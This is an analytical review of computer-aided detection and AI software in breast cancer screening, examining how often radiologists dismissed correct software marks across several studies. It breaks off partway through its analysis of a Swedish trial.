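# Cancers That Software Flags and Radiologists Dismiss: How Effectively Computer-Aided Detection Is Used

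## What computer-aided detection shows a radiologist, and what counts as a missed cancer

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious places on a medical image for a radiologist to check. Most of the research on it comes from breast screening, in which women without symptoms have regular breast X-rays (mammograms). Radiologists also use it on scans of the lungs and the colon. In its usual form, the software only places marks, and the radiologist decides whether to act on each one or dismiss it. Some dismissed marks are on cancers. In *Clinically missed cancer*, Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver (2012) tested how well radiologists use CAD and found that the radiologists ignored more than two-thirds of its marks. How much of a failure this is depends on how often such marks are right and whether anyone could have recognised those cancers at the time.

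### One mammogram, from image to decision

A screening examination normally consists of two images of each breast, one from above and one at an angle from the side. The procedure for reading them differs by country. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German routine. Two radiologists read the images independently, which is called double reading. If either finds the examination suspicious, both meet with a head radiologist in a consensus conference. If they still find it suspicious, the programme recalls the woman, or asks her back, for further tests such as ultrasound or magnetic resonance imaging (MRI).

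This second stage, in which another reader or a panel settles disputed or flagged examinations, is called arbitration. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Subclinical Breast Cancer Detection* explains that in Norway each reader scores each breast from 1 to 5, and even a single 2 ("probably benign") sends the examination to an arbitration meeting. In the United States, one radiologist typically reads each mammogram and decides alone.

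Eisemann and colleagues followed 461,818 German women. Radiologists read some of the women's mammograms with AI support. For every 1,000 women, about 118 examinations went to a consensus conference, 42 women were recalled for tests, 10 had a biopsy and 6 had cancer. The conferences therefore cleared nearly two-thirds of the examinations they reviewed. About 15 in 100 recalled women had cancer, which is the positive predictive value (PPV) of recall. Each PPV is specific to one type of signal, such as a recall, a mark or a biopsy, and is the share of those signals that turn out to be cancer.

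### How a score becomes a mark

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) 2022 guidance describes the parts of a typical detection program. The software first cleans up the image, for instance by filtering out noise and separating the organ from its surroundings. It then measures features of candidate regions, such as their shape. A classifier, a rule for combining the measurements, rates each region, and the software marks any region whose rating passes a threshold.

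In older CAD, programmers chose the features the software looked for. To find calcifications, the tiny specks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer, they had to describe their shape and pixel intensity. *Expanding Horizons* points out that the program could only be as accurate as that description. The US first approved CAD for mammograms in June 1998. The approved machine, the ImageChecker M1000, scanned X-ray film with a laser and displayed the images on video monitors with markers over the suspicious areas (FDA, 1998).

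Older CAD marked most cancers, but it also marked many places where there was no cancer. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, the researchers set the thresholds so that the software found about 85 percent of masses and 98 percent of calcifications. At those settings, it also made 1.5 false marks for masses and 1.0 for calcifications per four-film examination. Another older system, MammoReader, made an average of 3.3 false marks on a cancer-free examination, according to the FDA's 2002 safety summary, reproduced on Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK* page. A radiologist using these systems had to dismiss two or three marks on a typical normal mammogram.

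AI CAD uses deep learning. Developers train a neural network on large numbers of images with known outcomes, and the network learns its own features rather than relying on a programmed description of, for example, a calcification. Vara, the German system that Eisemann and colleagues studied, was trained on more than 2 million images, including over 200,000 on which radiologists had outlined the findings by hand.

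The output also includes more information than a symbol alone. *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* describes how Transpara, a Dutch product, works. The software looks for calcifications and soft-tissue lesions in all four views, combines them into suspicious regions and gives each region a score from 1 to 100. A look-up table then converts the highest region score into a score for the whole examination. Vara also uses the woman's earlier mammograms when they exist. Such scores go beyond detection, and the FDA classifies software that estimates how likely a lesion is to be cancer as diagnostic software, separate from software that only marks suspicious areas.

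Software that gives an examination a score can flag the whole examination as suspicious, as well as mark places on it. The threshold for flagging is a choice. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* used the Korean product Insight MMG with a threshold of 40 out of 100, chosen in earlier work to match the specificity of an average screening radiologist. *Comparative analysis of diagnostic performance in mammography* used the same product with a threshold of 10.

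*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice matters, with figures collected at Johns Hopkins. The version of Transpara used there sorts examinations into low, intermediate and elevated risk. The table covers 19,287 women with no earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips, 164 of whom had cancer.

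| | Flag only "elevated" | Flag "intermediate" and "elevated" |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations flagged | 595 (3.1%) | 6,963 (36.1%) |
| Sensitivity: share of cancers flagged | 49.4% | 92.1% |
| Specificity: share of cancer-free examinations not flagged | 97.3% | 64.4% |
| PPV: share of flagged examinations with cancer | 13.6% | 2.2% |

Sensitivity and specificity apply to radiologists in the same way, with "reported as suspicious" in place of "flagged". Lowering the threshold nearly doubles the share of cancers that the software catches, but it cuts each flag's value as evidence of cancer by a factor of six. So the claim that "the AI flagged this cancer" means little unless we know how many other women it flagged. AI CAD can also leave more false marks than the older systems did. *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Detection of Invasive Lobular Carcinoma* reports an AI product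 that left 3.9 per mammogram.

Counts of flagged examinations overstate how often the software marked the cancer, because it can flag an examination but mark the wrong part of the breast. Across their whole study, Ambinder and colleagues counted 18 cancers that were diagnosed within a year of a negative reading. The software had rated 10 of those examinations intermediate or elevated, but in 7 of the 10 it had marked a different part of the breast.

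### Where the output enters the reading

The original US instruction was to read the films before looking at the marks. With ImageChecker, the radiologist reviewed the films in the ordinary way, switched on the machine, then went back to the marked areas on the film to see whether any had escaped notice. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record gives the purpose as minimising "observational oversights". A mark can add a recall, but radiologists must not disregard a finding because the software left it unmarked, a warning that *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* (Nover, Jagtap and colleagues, 2009) repeats. MammoReader's safety summary states that the software helps only if the radiologist agrees that the marked region is suspicious.

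Reading the images before seeing the software's output helps radiologists avoid automation bias, the habit of following software when it is wrong, which includes assuming that an unmarked image shows no cancer. The opposite fault, automation neglect, is giving the output less weight than its accuracy warrants. Reading first takes longer because the radiologist in effect looks twice.

Many AI products now show their marks and scores from the start, which is called concurrent reading. This is quicker to set up but harder to study, because nobody records what the radiologist would have concluded alone. If a marked cancer goes unreported, it is hard to tell whether the radiologist overlooked the mark, considered and rejected it, or had already made up their mind.

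In a third arrangement, the software itself acts as a reader. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* tested AI in place of human readers in Denmark, using a threshold to turn its scores into verdicts comparable with a radiologist's. Eisemann and colleagues mention other variants, including AI as an extra reader that refers examinations to arbitration, and AI that sorts examinations by whether they need one human reader or two. When the software's flag sends an examination to arbitration, the decision to dismiss the flag is shared by a panel.

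With Vara, the radiologist first reads the examination unaided. An alert appears only if the radiologist calls the examination unsuspicious and the software's score is in roughly the top 1.5 percent. The alert suggests a location, which the radiologist must accept or reject. The developers call this a safety net. Eisemann and colleagues argue that it limits automation bias, which seems right for the alert. But Vara also tags well over half of examinations as "normal" in the worklist before anyone reads them, and Eisemann and colleagues concede that this tag may exploit automation bias. The alert is useful for studying dismissals because every rejection leaves a record.

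### Three ways to miss a cancer, and which of them a mark can repair

Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and their colleagues tracked clinicians' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, and divided the misses into three kinds, which Wu and Wolfe (2019) review in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*. In a search error, the eyes never land on the cancer. In a recognition error, they land on it briefly and move on. In a decision error, they stay on it for a long time or keep coming back, so the reader evidently noticed something but did not report it. In the original lung study, about 30 percent of misses were search errors, 25 percent were recognition errors and 45 percent were decision errors.

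These shares are less certain than they appear. A single cut-off in viewing time, which *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts at about half a second, separates recognition errors from decision errors. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* argues that different abnormalities take different times to recognise, so one cut-off will misclassify some misses. Other methods also give different proportions. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* attributes 60 to 80 percent of radiologists' errors to failing to identify the abnormality, and the rest to misjudging it.

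The distinction matters for CAD because a mark only shows the reader where to look, which is what a reader needs after a search error. In a pilot study with chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, readers who had marks from the start found the lesion sooner and looked at it for longer. A mark can also help after a recognition error by making the reader look again more slowly, but the reader still has to notice something suspicious there.

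In a decision error, the reader has already examined the spot and judged it harmless, so a plain mark only points to it again. To change that judgement, the software would have to provide a reason to think the spot is more dangerous than it looks. A score might do this if the reader trusts it, but an asterisk probably will not, because the software puts two or three marks on a typical normal examination.

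The FDA's 1998 account of missed cancers already implied this limit. It estimated that for every 80 cancers US screening detected, another 20 went undetected until later. All 20 had visible features, but the radiologist overlooked them in about half of the cases, and in the other half they looked benign. Marks designed to catch oversights could clearly help with the overlooked cancers, but it was doubtful that they would help with the ones that looked benign.

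### How anyone knows that a cancer was missed

When a radiologist calls a screening examination normal, nobody yet knows whether the radiologist has missed a cancer. A cancer that may have been missed comes to light months or years later, as either an interval cancer or a next-round cancer. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a negative screening examination and before the next is due, often because the woman has felt a lump. A next-round cancer is one found at the following screening examination. Researchers then return to the earlier images and check whether the software marked the place where the cancer was later found, either by running the software on those images or by looking up its original output.

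The number of cancers counted as missed depends on how long a study follows women after the mammogram. Ambinder and colleagues followed them for a year, and the Danish study followed them until the next screening or for 24 months. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* reviewed six studies that reported error rates. Two of them counted only cancers found at screening and left out interval cancers, so their counts could not include a cancer that every reader missed.

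Not every interval cancer counts as a miss. Some tumours develop between examinations, and some do not show on a mammogram. Ambinder and colleagues found 18 interval cancers, 9 of them detected by MRI, which picks up many cancers that X-rays do not. Calling a cancer missed requires someone to review the old images and decide that it was visible and suspicious enough to act on, and that reviewer usually already knows where the cancer was. In MammoReader's main clinical test, the radiologists had the later films and reports while they judged the earlier films, and the FDA warns in its summary that this may have made the estimate of what the software could have caught too high.

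Studies of how radiologists use CAD need a narrower category, the unaided miss, which is a cancer that the radiologist did not report before seeing the software's output. Robert Nishikawa, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies*, explains that the software can only have an effect on cancers that radiologists miss. Screening finds around five cancers among every 1,000 women, and radiologists detect most of those unaided, so even a large screening programme produces few cases in which a correct mark could have made the difference.

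## How often radiologists dismissed correct marks from older software

Because unaided misses are rare, early researchers ran the software on archived mammograms from women whose cancers were found at a later screening. *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Burhenne, 2000) started with 1,083 cancers found at 13 facilities. Earlier films were available for 427, and in 286 of those cases the cancer was visible in retrospect. Panels of radiologists read these earlier films without knowing the outcome and judged that 115 warranted recall. The software marked the cancer in 89 of the 115, or 77 percent.

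Burhenne concluded that CAD could cut the rate of missed cancers by 77 percent without raising the recall rate. Radiologists had found 427 cancers and missed 115, a sensitivity of 79 percent. CAD marked 89 of the missed cancers, and catching all 89 would have raised sensitivity to 95 percent.

The two halves of that conclusion do not fit together well. The 77 percent figure holds only if a radiologist acts on every correct mark, but the recall rate came from 14 working radiologists, who recalled 8.3 percent of women before they had the software and 7.6 percent afterwards. A flat recall rate is reassuring about false alarms, but it would also be expected if the radiologists were dismissing almost everything the software marked.

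*Mammographic characteristics of 115 missed cancers later detected with screening mammography* (Birdwell, Ikeda and colleagues, 2001) examined the same collection in more detail. The software marked 30 of 35 missed calcifications and 58 of 80 missed masses, again 77 percent overall. Because the two papers share their cases, this is one finding published twice. Birdwell and colleagues suggested that radiologists most often missed masses because of a distracting lesion elsewhere (44 percent) and calcifications because of dense breast tissue (34 percent). A mark could plausibly help a distracted reader, but neither paper tested whether it did.

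Publicity for studies that ran the software on old films tended to ignore whether radiologists would act on its marks. In its press release *Computers Significantly Increase Breast Cancer Detection Rate* (2004), the Radiological Society of North America announced that specialists using the software had the potential to identify 71 percent of missed cancers. That figure was the share the software had marked when researchers ran it on old films. By contrast, AuntMinnie's *CAD may unmask unsuspected cancers in diagnostic mammo* reports that another team conceded it had "no proof" that a radiologist using the software would act on its marks.

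### Eight radiologists and 69 missed cancers

Nishikawa and colleagues tested whether radiologists would act on the software's marks. They assembled 300 film examinations that radiologists had read as normal in practice. In 234 cases the reading was right, and the women stayed free of cancer for at least two years. In the other 66 women, radiologists had missed a total of 69 cancers; three of the women had two each. At least one of two reviewing radiologists could see each cancer in retrospect.

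Eight radiologists read the set. For each suspicious spot, they recorded the location, a rating on BI-RADS (the standard American scale for mammogram findings) and their confidence that the woman needed further tests. They then looked at the software's marks and rated the films again. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists prove hasty in dismissing breast CAD* describes the program as state of the art in 2003. The study is valuable because the first rating shows what each radiologist missed without the software.

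Health Imaging's *AJR*, a news report on the full paper, gives the main counts, and the rest follow by arithmetic. These are averages per radiologist:

| | Cancers | Share of all 69 |
|---|---|---|
| Found before seeing the marks | about 38 | 55% |
| Missed at first, marked, then reported | 3.75 | 5% |
| Missed at first, marked, and still not reported | 9.25 | 13% |
| Missed at first and not marked | about 18 | 26% |

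On average, each radiologist therefore had about 13 chances to catch a missed cancer with the software's help, and dismissed the software's mark in 9.25 of them, or 71 percent. Across the eight readers, that makes 74 dismissals out of 104 chances. The 104 are not independent, since they come from the same 69 cancers, and a few lesions that every reader dismissed could account for many of the 74.

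The paper's abstract reports a 9.9 percent increase in sensitivity, which is the extra 3.75 cancers divided by the 38 that a radiologist had already found. As a share of all 69 cancers, sensitivity rose from 55 percent to about 61 percent. A radiologist who accepted all 13 correct marks would have found 51 of the 69, or 74 percent.

Even that radiologist would have missed the 18 cancers that the software did not mark. The software's omissions led to about twice as many missed cancers as the radiologists' dismissals did.

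The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality also presents the 71 percent misleadingly when it writes, in its summary of Nishikawa and colleagues, that radiologists ignored more than two-thirds of the prompts the system provided. The figure covers only correct marks on cancers that the reader had just missed. Radiologists ignored a far larger share of all the marks, and rightly, because nearly all of them were false. The corrected abstract is also imprecise, because it refers to 71 percent of "missed cancer cases". A radiologist missed about 31 cancers unaided and dismissed correct marks on about 30 percent of them.

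The version that Nishikawa presented at a conference in 2006 has slightly different numbers. In that version, sensitivity rose from 58 to 64 percent and radiologists dismissed 70 percent of the correct marks. The conclusion is the same, and the journal's figures are the ones to use.

### More cancers, but also more recalls

The eight radiologists recalled an average of 86 women with the marks and 76 without them. In their abstract, Nishikawa and colleagues report relative increases of 12.1 percent in recalls (95 percent confidence interval 7.3 to 20) and 9.9 percent in sensitivity (3.4 to 19).

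Accounts differ on whether the extra women recalled had cancer. Diagnostic Imaging, which gives 85 recalls instead of 86, reports that all of them were among the 234 women without cancer. In that case, the marks led to fewer than four more detected cancers and nine or ten more false alarms per reader. If the counts cover all 300 women, as Health Imaging seems to imply, nearly four of the ten extra recalls were of women with cancer.

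Either way, recalls and sensitivity rose together. Any radiologist can find more cancers by recalling more women, even without software. The marks may have made the readers more willing to recall without helping them judge which spots were dangerous.

To separate the two explanations, Nishikawa and colleagues used a statistic that does not depend on a reader's threshold for recall. This statistic, the "figure of merit" from jackknife alternative free-response receiver operating characteristic analysis, is roughly the chance that a reader gives a real cancer a higher confidence rating than the most suspicious-looking spot on a normal woman's films. It should rise if the marks helped readers tell cancers from harmless spots, and stay the same if they only lowered the threshold.

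It rose from 0.641 to 0.659. The confidence interval for the difference runs from -0.001 to 0.036 (p = 0.06), which just includes zero. Judgement probably improved slightly, but the study does not establish this.

The radiologists were clearly examining the marks and telling correct ones from false ones with some success. Diagnostic Imaging reports about two false marks per examination, or 600 in the whole set. Each radiologist made about ten extra recalls after seeing the marks, so false marks changed the decision less than 2 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for correct marks on missed cancers.

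To reach the hypothetical 74 percent, a radiologist would have had to pick out 13 correct marks from about 600 false ones. Acting on every mark would have meant recalling most of the women in the study.

Readers were twice as likely to reject a correct mark when the cancer was visible in both views of the breast but the software had marked it in only one. According to Diagnostic Imaging, this is because these cancers are often very subtle. But in a separate study presented at the same meeting, the software marked 65 percent of masses on only one view, so a radiologist who treats a missing second mark as reassurance will often be wrong.

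According to Health Imaging, less experienced radiologists relied on the software more, gained more from it and ignored fewer correct marks. They may have trusted it more, or they may have missed easier cancers to begin with, so the marks pointed them to lesions that were obvious on a second look. The published counts are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The test differed from ordinary screening. More than one in five of the women had cancer, compared with about one in 200 in a screening programme, and readers who know that a test set contains many cancers have good reason to take marks seriously. In practice, the software might help find one cancer in every 1,000 women, as Nishikawa told Yeager in *In CAD We Trust?*, so radiologists may well dismiss more than 71 percent of correct marks. The eight readers also may not have been typical of radiologists who read mammograms.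 But the 71 percent figure could also be too high, because some of the 69 cancers may have been too faint for anyone to act on. Only one of two reviewers had to see each cancer, and the reviewers already knew that the woman had developed it.

### A similar rate among 19 Italian radiologists

An earlier Italian experiment produced nearly the same result, although the paper did not report it as a dismissal rate. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003) recruited 19 radiologists from the screening programme in Tuscany. The test set contained mammograms from 120 women, all originally reported as negative by the Florence programme. Of these women, 89 remained free of cancer and 31 developed an interval cancer within two years.

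Reviewers had sorted the 31 cancers by how visible they were on the earlier films. Eleven were "false negatives", meaning a reviewer could clearly see an abnormality without the later films. The other 20 showed only "minimal signs", which are easy to identify mainly in hindsight.

The radiologists read the whole set unaided, then read it again one to two weeks later with printouts of the software's marks, which averaged 2.8 per examination. In each round they made 589 readings of women with cancer. They reported the cancer in 190 of these (32 percent) unaided and in 248 (42 percent) with the marks. Among women without cancer, the recall rate rose from 17 to 24 percent.

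The number of dismissed marks can be worked out from the paper's other counts:

- The software marked 15 of the 31 cancers. (The paper also gives 16 in one place, but its breakdown by visibility and its later calculations fit 15.) With 19 radiologists, that makes 285 readings of a marked cancer.
- In the 304 readings of unmarked cancers, radiologists reported the cancer 77 times unaided. The other 113 of their 190 unaided detections were therefore of marked cancers.
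- This leaves 172 readings in which a radiologist had missed a marked cancer. The marks led to 58 recoveries, so in the other 114 readings, or 66 percent, the radiologist did not act.

That is close to the 71 percent in Nishikawa and colleagues, which came from different readers in a different country. It is based on only 15 cancers. Some of the 58 recoveries may also have happened without the marks, because radiologists who read the same films twice do not always reach the same conclusion. In that case the true dismissal rate would be higher.

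Ciatto and colleagues scored the second reading in a way that makes the software look more helpful than it was. In keeping with the intended use of CAD, they counted detections gained when the software marked a cancer but ignored any lost when it did not. Their readers, however, seem to have dropped some suspicions because the software had not marked them. For the 16 unmarked cancers, the number of readings that reported suspicion fell from 77 without the software to 31 with it. If those 46 losses are counted, the radiologists found the cancer in at most 202 of the 589 readings with CAD, or 34 percent, barely above the 32 percent they found alone.

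The gains were also uneven. Detection of the clearly visible cancers rose from 50 to 63 percent under the paper's scoring. Detection of those with minimal signs rose from 22 to 31 percent, but recalls of healthy women rose almost as much. Ciatto and colleagues remark that recalling 20 to 25 percent of the women at random would have found almost as many of the minimal-sign cancers.

At these dismissal rates, the software would help much less than the early studies suggested. If radiologists accept about 30 percent of correct marks on cancers they have missed, they would recover around 27 of Burhenne's 89 marked cancers, raising sensitivity from 79 percent to about 84 percent instead of 95. They might do somewhat better, because a panel that didn't know the outcome had already judged Burhenne's cancers suspicious enough for recall.

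### About one correct mark in eleven in a British trial

A much lower figure comes from the Computer-Aided Detection Evaluation Trial II (CADET II), a British trial in which one reader with CAD performed about as well as two readers without it. *Mammographic features of breast cancers at single reading* (2010) covers the 28,204 women whose mammograms were read both ways, among whom the trial found 227 cancers. Fiona Gilbert of the University of Aberdeen and colleagues examined how the single reader had responded to the software's marks.

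The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports results for 201 cancers with known data on the software's marks. The reader using CAD recalled 160 of them and ignored 16 that the software had marked correctly. The wording leaves it unclear whether all 160 had a correct mark, but the breakdown by lesion type suggests that they did. The breakdown lists 172 correctly marked cancers and omits one small category, which would bring the total close to 176, the sum of 160 and 16. If so, the reader dismissed 16 of 176 correctly marked cancers, or 9 percent.

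An earlier conference report, AuntMinnie's *Mammography CAD recalls baffle CADET II researchers*, put the rate at which radiologists dismissed correct marks at 12 percent, using all 227 cancers. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but around one in ten.

Readers dismissed correct marks on 6 of 117 masses (5 percent), 5 of 48 microcalcifications (10 percent) and 4 of 7 parenchymal distortions (57 percent). A parenchymal distortion is a place where the breast tissue looks pulled out of its normal pattern, often with no distinct lump. According to the 2010 paper, the software marked only half of the distortions, compared with 87 percent of masses and every microcalcification. The number of distortions is very small, but the software and the readers seem to have done worst on the same kind of cancer, where a second opinion would have been most useful.

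Subtlety also made a large difference. Readers ignored 12 of 31 subtle lesions. If all 31 had correct marks, readers dismissed only 4 of the roughly 145 more obvious cancers, or about 3 percent. Breast density, lesion size, and the size and number of the marks had no evident effect on readers' decisions. Gilbert was puzzled about why readers "behave inconsistently" in a small proportion of cases.

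### Why 71 percent and 9 percent can both be right

The two percentages cover different sets of marks. Gilbert's team counted every correct mark, including those on cancers that the reader would have recalled anyway. A reader can hardly dismiss a mark on a cancer they have already decided to recall. Nishikawa's team counted only the marks on cancers that the reader had missed.

A made-up example using the CADET II totals shows how the same readers could produce both figures. Suppose the software correctly marks 176 cancers and the reader finds 153 of them unaided. A mark could change the outcome for the other 23. If the reader accepts 7 of those marks and dismisses 16, the dismissal rate is 9 percent of all correct marks and 70 percent of the marks that could have helped. AuntMinnie's account does not include what the reader concluded before seeing the marks, so the real split is unknown,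 but the CADET II figures do not conflict with Nishikawa's.

Older British data show a higher rate of dismissal when easy cancers are excluded. Gilbert and her colleagues had a new reader use CAD to assess mammograms from 1996 that two readers had already assessed. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* reports that the software correctly marked 119 cancers and the new reader did not recall 22 of them, or 18 percent. The paper cites a smaller study by Taylor and colleagues in which readers failed to recall 22 percent.

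The conference version, Gilbert, McGee and colleagues (2005), in *The Effect of CAD Prompts on Reader Behaviour*, breaks the result down by when each cancer had come to light. For cancers that the 1996 readers had found themselves, the new reader acted on 76 of 83 correct marks and dismissed 8 percent. For cancers that appeared later, the reader did much worse:

- Of 16 marked cancers that emerged before the next screening, the reader acted on 9.
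- Of 16 that the next screening found, the reader probably acted on 11. (The abstract prints 9 but gives the share as 69 percent, and only 11 fits both that share and the stated total.)
- Of 7 that emerged later still, the reader acted on 2.

That makes 17 dismissals out of 39, or 44 percent. This rate falls between the British trial's 9 percent and Nishikawa's 71 percent, as expected, because the original two readers had missed these cancers but the new reader might have found them without the software. The new reader recalled 21 later cancers that had no correct mark, so he or she probably found some of the marked ones unaided too.

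| Source | Which correct marks count | Dismissed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuntMinnie on CADET II | All | 16 of about 176 | 9% |
| *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* | All | 22 of 119 | 18% |
| Gilbert and colleagues | Those on cancers that earlier readers had missed | 17 of 39 | 44% |
| Ciatto and colleagues | Those on cancers that the same reader had missed | 114 of 172 readings | 66% |
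| Nishikawa and colleagues | Those on cancers that the same reader had missed | 9.25 of 13 per reader | 71% |

The last two rows come closest to measuring how well radiologists use CAD, because they cover only the cases in which the software could have helped. The first row better shows how often a radiologist overrules the software on any cancer. Its rate will always be lower because it also reflects the radiologist's own skill at finding cancers, so a very good radiologist who ignored the marks could score close to zero.

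AuntMinnie's *Ignoring breast CAD detections cuts sensitivity* describes a review of missed cancers at Elizabeth Wende Breast Care in Rochester, New York, where two radiologists read each examination with CAD. Stamatia Destounis and colleagues identified 60 cancers that were visible in retrospect on earlier mammograms. The software had marked 24 of them, or 40 percent, on the most recent earlier examination, but nobody had acted on the marks. The earlier CAD output was no longer available for 13 others, so the true share may be nearer half.

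That 40 percent is the share of missed cancers that had a mark, not the share of marks that radiologists dismissed. The second share is 100 percent in this group because the review included only cancers that radiologists had missed. The equivalent of the 40 percent figure from Nishikawa and colleagues is 34 percent, since each radiologist still missed about 27 cancers after using the software and about 9 of those had a correct mark. In CADET II, 68 percent of the 29 cancers that only the double readers recalled had a correct mark that the single reader had seen and dismissed, according to AuntMinnie.

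## What happens to cancers flagged by current AI in screening programmes

Researchers who tested older CAD usually started with women they already knew to have cancer, and had to find out what radiologists did with the marks. Screening programmes that use AI can record every flag and dismissal, but a cancer that was flagged and dismissed may not be diagnosed for two or three years.

Four studies count the flags and record what radiologists did with them. In the PRAIM study, Eisemann and colleagues recorded how German radiologists responded to Vara's alerts. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues) analyses a Swedish trial in which AI read every mammogram alongside two radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) covers nearly the same arrangement at six German sites. *Impact of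 using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) uses old mammograms from 50,000 British women. Working readers arbitrated the cases again, with AI in place of one of the two original readers.

Only Warren and colleagues counted the cancers among the dismissed flags, which they could do because enough time had passed since the mammograms for those cancers to appear. The other three studies counted the cancers that radiologists found by accepting flags, so they give only an indication of how many were missed when radiologists dismissed flags.

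| | Flags dismissed | Follow-up | Cancers among the dismissed flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisemann and colleagues | 1,156 | At least 200 days | Not counted |
| Dembrower and colleagues | 1,800 | Interval-cancer analysis planned | Not counted |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 712 | Too short for later cancers | Not counted |
| Warren and colleagues | 2,400 | 39 months | 93 |

### Germany: alerts after a normal verdict

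Vara shows an alert only when the radiologist is about to clear a woman. Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the software's score passed the alert threshold 3,959 times. No alert appeared in 1,726 of those cases, presumably because the radiologist using the software already thought the examination suspicious. Alerts appeared in the other 2,233 cases. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them and rejected 1,156 (52 percent).

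An accepted alert only sends the examination to the consensus conference. The conferences recalled 541 of the 1,077 women and cleared the other 536, so about half of the alerts dropped out at each stage. Of the 541 women recalled, 204 had cancer (142 invasive, 61 in situ and one unclear), a PPV of 38 percent, compared with 14.5 percent for all recalls in the AI group.

These alerts were much better evidence of cancer than the marks of older CAD. At least one alert in eleven was on a woman with cancer, even if every rejected alert was false. A radiologist who rejects half of such alerts could be discarding many cancers or separating true alerts from false ones very well, and the published counts are consistent with both.

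Eisemann and colleagues say they do not know whether rejecting an alert protects women from needless recall and overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or is a missed opportunity. They leave the question to a follow-up of two to three years.

Norwegian data allow a rough guess. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* tested a similar "safety net" score on women whose outcomes were known. When the software flagged the highest-scoring 1 percent of examinations, it caught 147 women who later had an interval cancer. At 2 percent, it caught 265. Among flagged women in whom radiologists found no cancer at screening, about 2 in 100 later had an interval cancer.

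PRAIM's alert threshold was about 1.5 percent, between those two settings. At the Norwegian rate, the 1,156 rejected alerts would include about 19 to 27 interval cancers, compared with the 204 cancers found through accepted alerts. The true number could be lower, because the German radiologists had already accepted the alerts they found convincing. It could also be higher, because the Norwegian figures leave out next-round cancers.

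The German counts are also hard to interpret because the alert goes to one reader, while a second reader judges the same examination independently. The second reader might have referred some of the women with the 204 cancers to the conference even without the alert, although Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would have been missed. Similarly, a woman may have been referred even though one reader rejected the alert, because the other reader thought her mammogram suspicious.

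Radiologists also chose whether to use the AI software for each examination. Some used it to get quickly through the mammograms it had tagged as normal, then switched to their ordinary viewer for the rest. They switched because for part of the study the AI viewer could not enlarge all four images together, and notes made in different viewers did not display properly at the conference. As a result, many of the highest-scoring examinations never produced an alert. In the control group, no radiologist saw the warning for another 3,140 examinations that passed the threshold.

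The radiologists seem to have taken the alerts seriously. They spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations with an alert, compared with 30 seconds on those with neither an alert nor a "normal" tag. They would have spent some of the extra time responding to the alert itself, but there was enough for a proper second look.

### Sweden: which flags a panel acts on

In the Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and Insight MMG each read the mammograms of 54,991 women between April 2021 and June 2022. The 5,489 examinations flagged by at least one of the three went to a consensus discussion. Dembrower and colleagues grouped these examinations by which of the three had flagged them. The last column below shows the number of cancers found per 100 flags, calculated from their counts.

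| Who flagged the examination | Flags | Recalled | Cancers found | PPV of recall | Cancers found per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 1.0 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% | 9.7 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34% | 28.3 |

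The top two rows make the obvious comparison. The software and a lone radiologist raised almost the same number of flags. The panel recalled three times as many women on the radiologist's word, yet found half as many cancers among them. (There are only 28 cancers in the two rows together, so chance could just about account for the difference in cancers, though not for the difference in recalls.)

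The third and fourth rows differ even more. When both radiologists flagged an exam and the software did not, the panel recalled more than half of the women and found cancer in one of every 40. When the software and only one radiologist flagged it, the panel recalled fewer women and found cancer in one of every four.

The panel may have been too strict with the software, and Dembrower and colleagues lean towards that view. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they wrote that the result "suggests a differential reliance on decision support" depending on whether it came from AI or a colleague, and that the benefits of AI may therefore be underestimated.

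The PPVs alone cannot establish this. A PPV is an average over all the women the panel recalled, while strictness depends on the borderline cases, both the women it narrowly decided to recall and those it narrowly decided not to.

Suppose the panel recalls every woman whose chance of cancer is at least 2 percent, whether AI or a radiologist flagged her. Suppose also that the AI-only flags consist of 40 women with an alarming spot and a 45 percent chance of cancer, 46 borderline women with a 2 percent chance, and 1,800 women with almost no chance. The panel recalls the first 86 and finds about 19 cancers, which gives the observed PPV of 22 percent. If the single-radiologist flags consist of 263 women whose chances are all between 2 and 5 percent and average 3.4 percent, the panel recalls them all and finds nine cancers. The PPVs differ by a factor of six even though the panel applied the same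 threshold to both groups.

A low PPV is more informative about a panel's recall threshold than a high one. If a panel recalls every woman above a certain risk and judges the risks correctly on average, the average risk among the women it recalls must be at least as high as that threshold. So the panel's threshold was at most about 3.4 percent for single-radiologist flags and 22 percent for AI-only flags. This is good evidence that the panel was lenient with radiologists, but it doesn't show whether the panel was strict with the software, because the threshold for AI-only flags could be anywhere below 22 percent.

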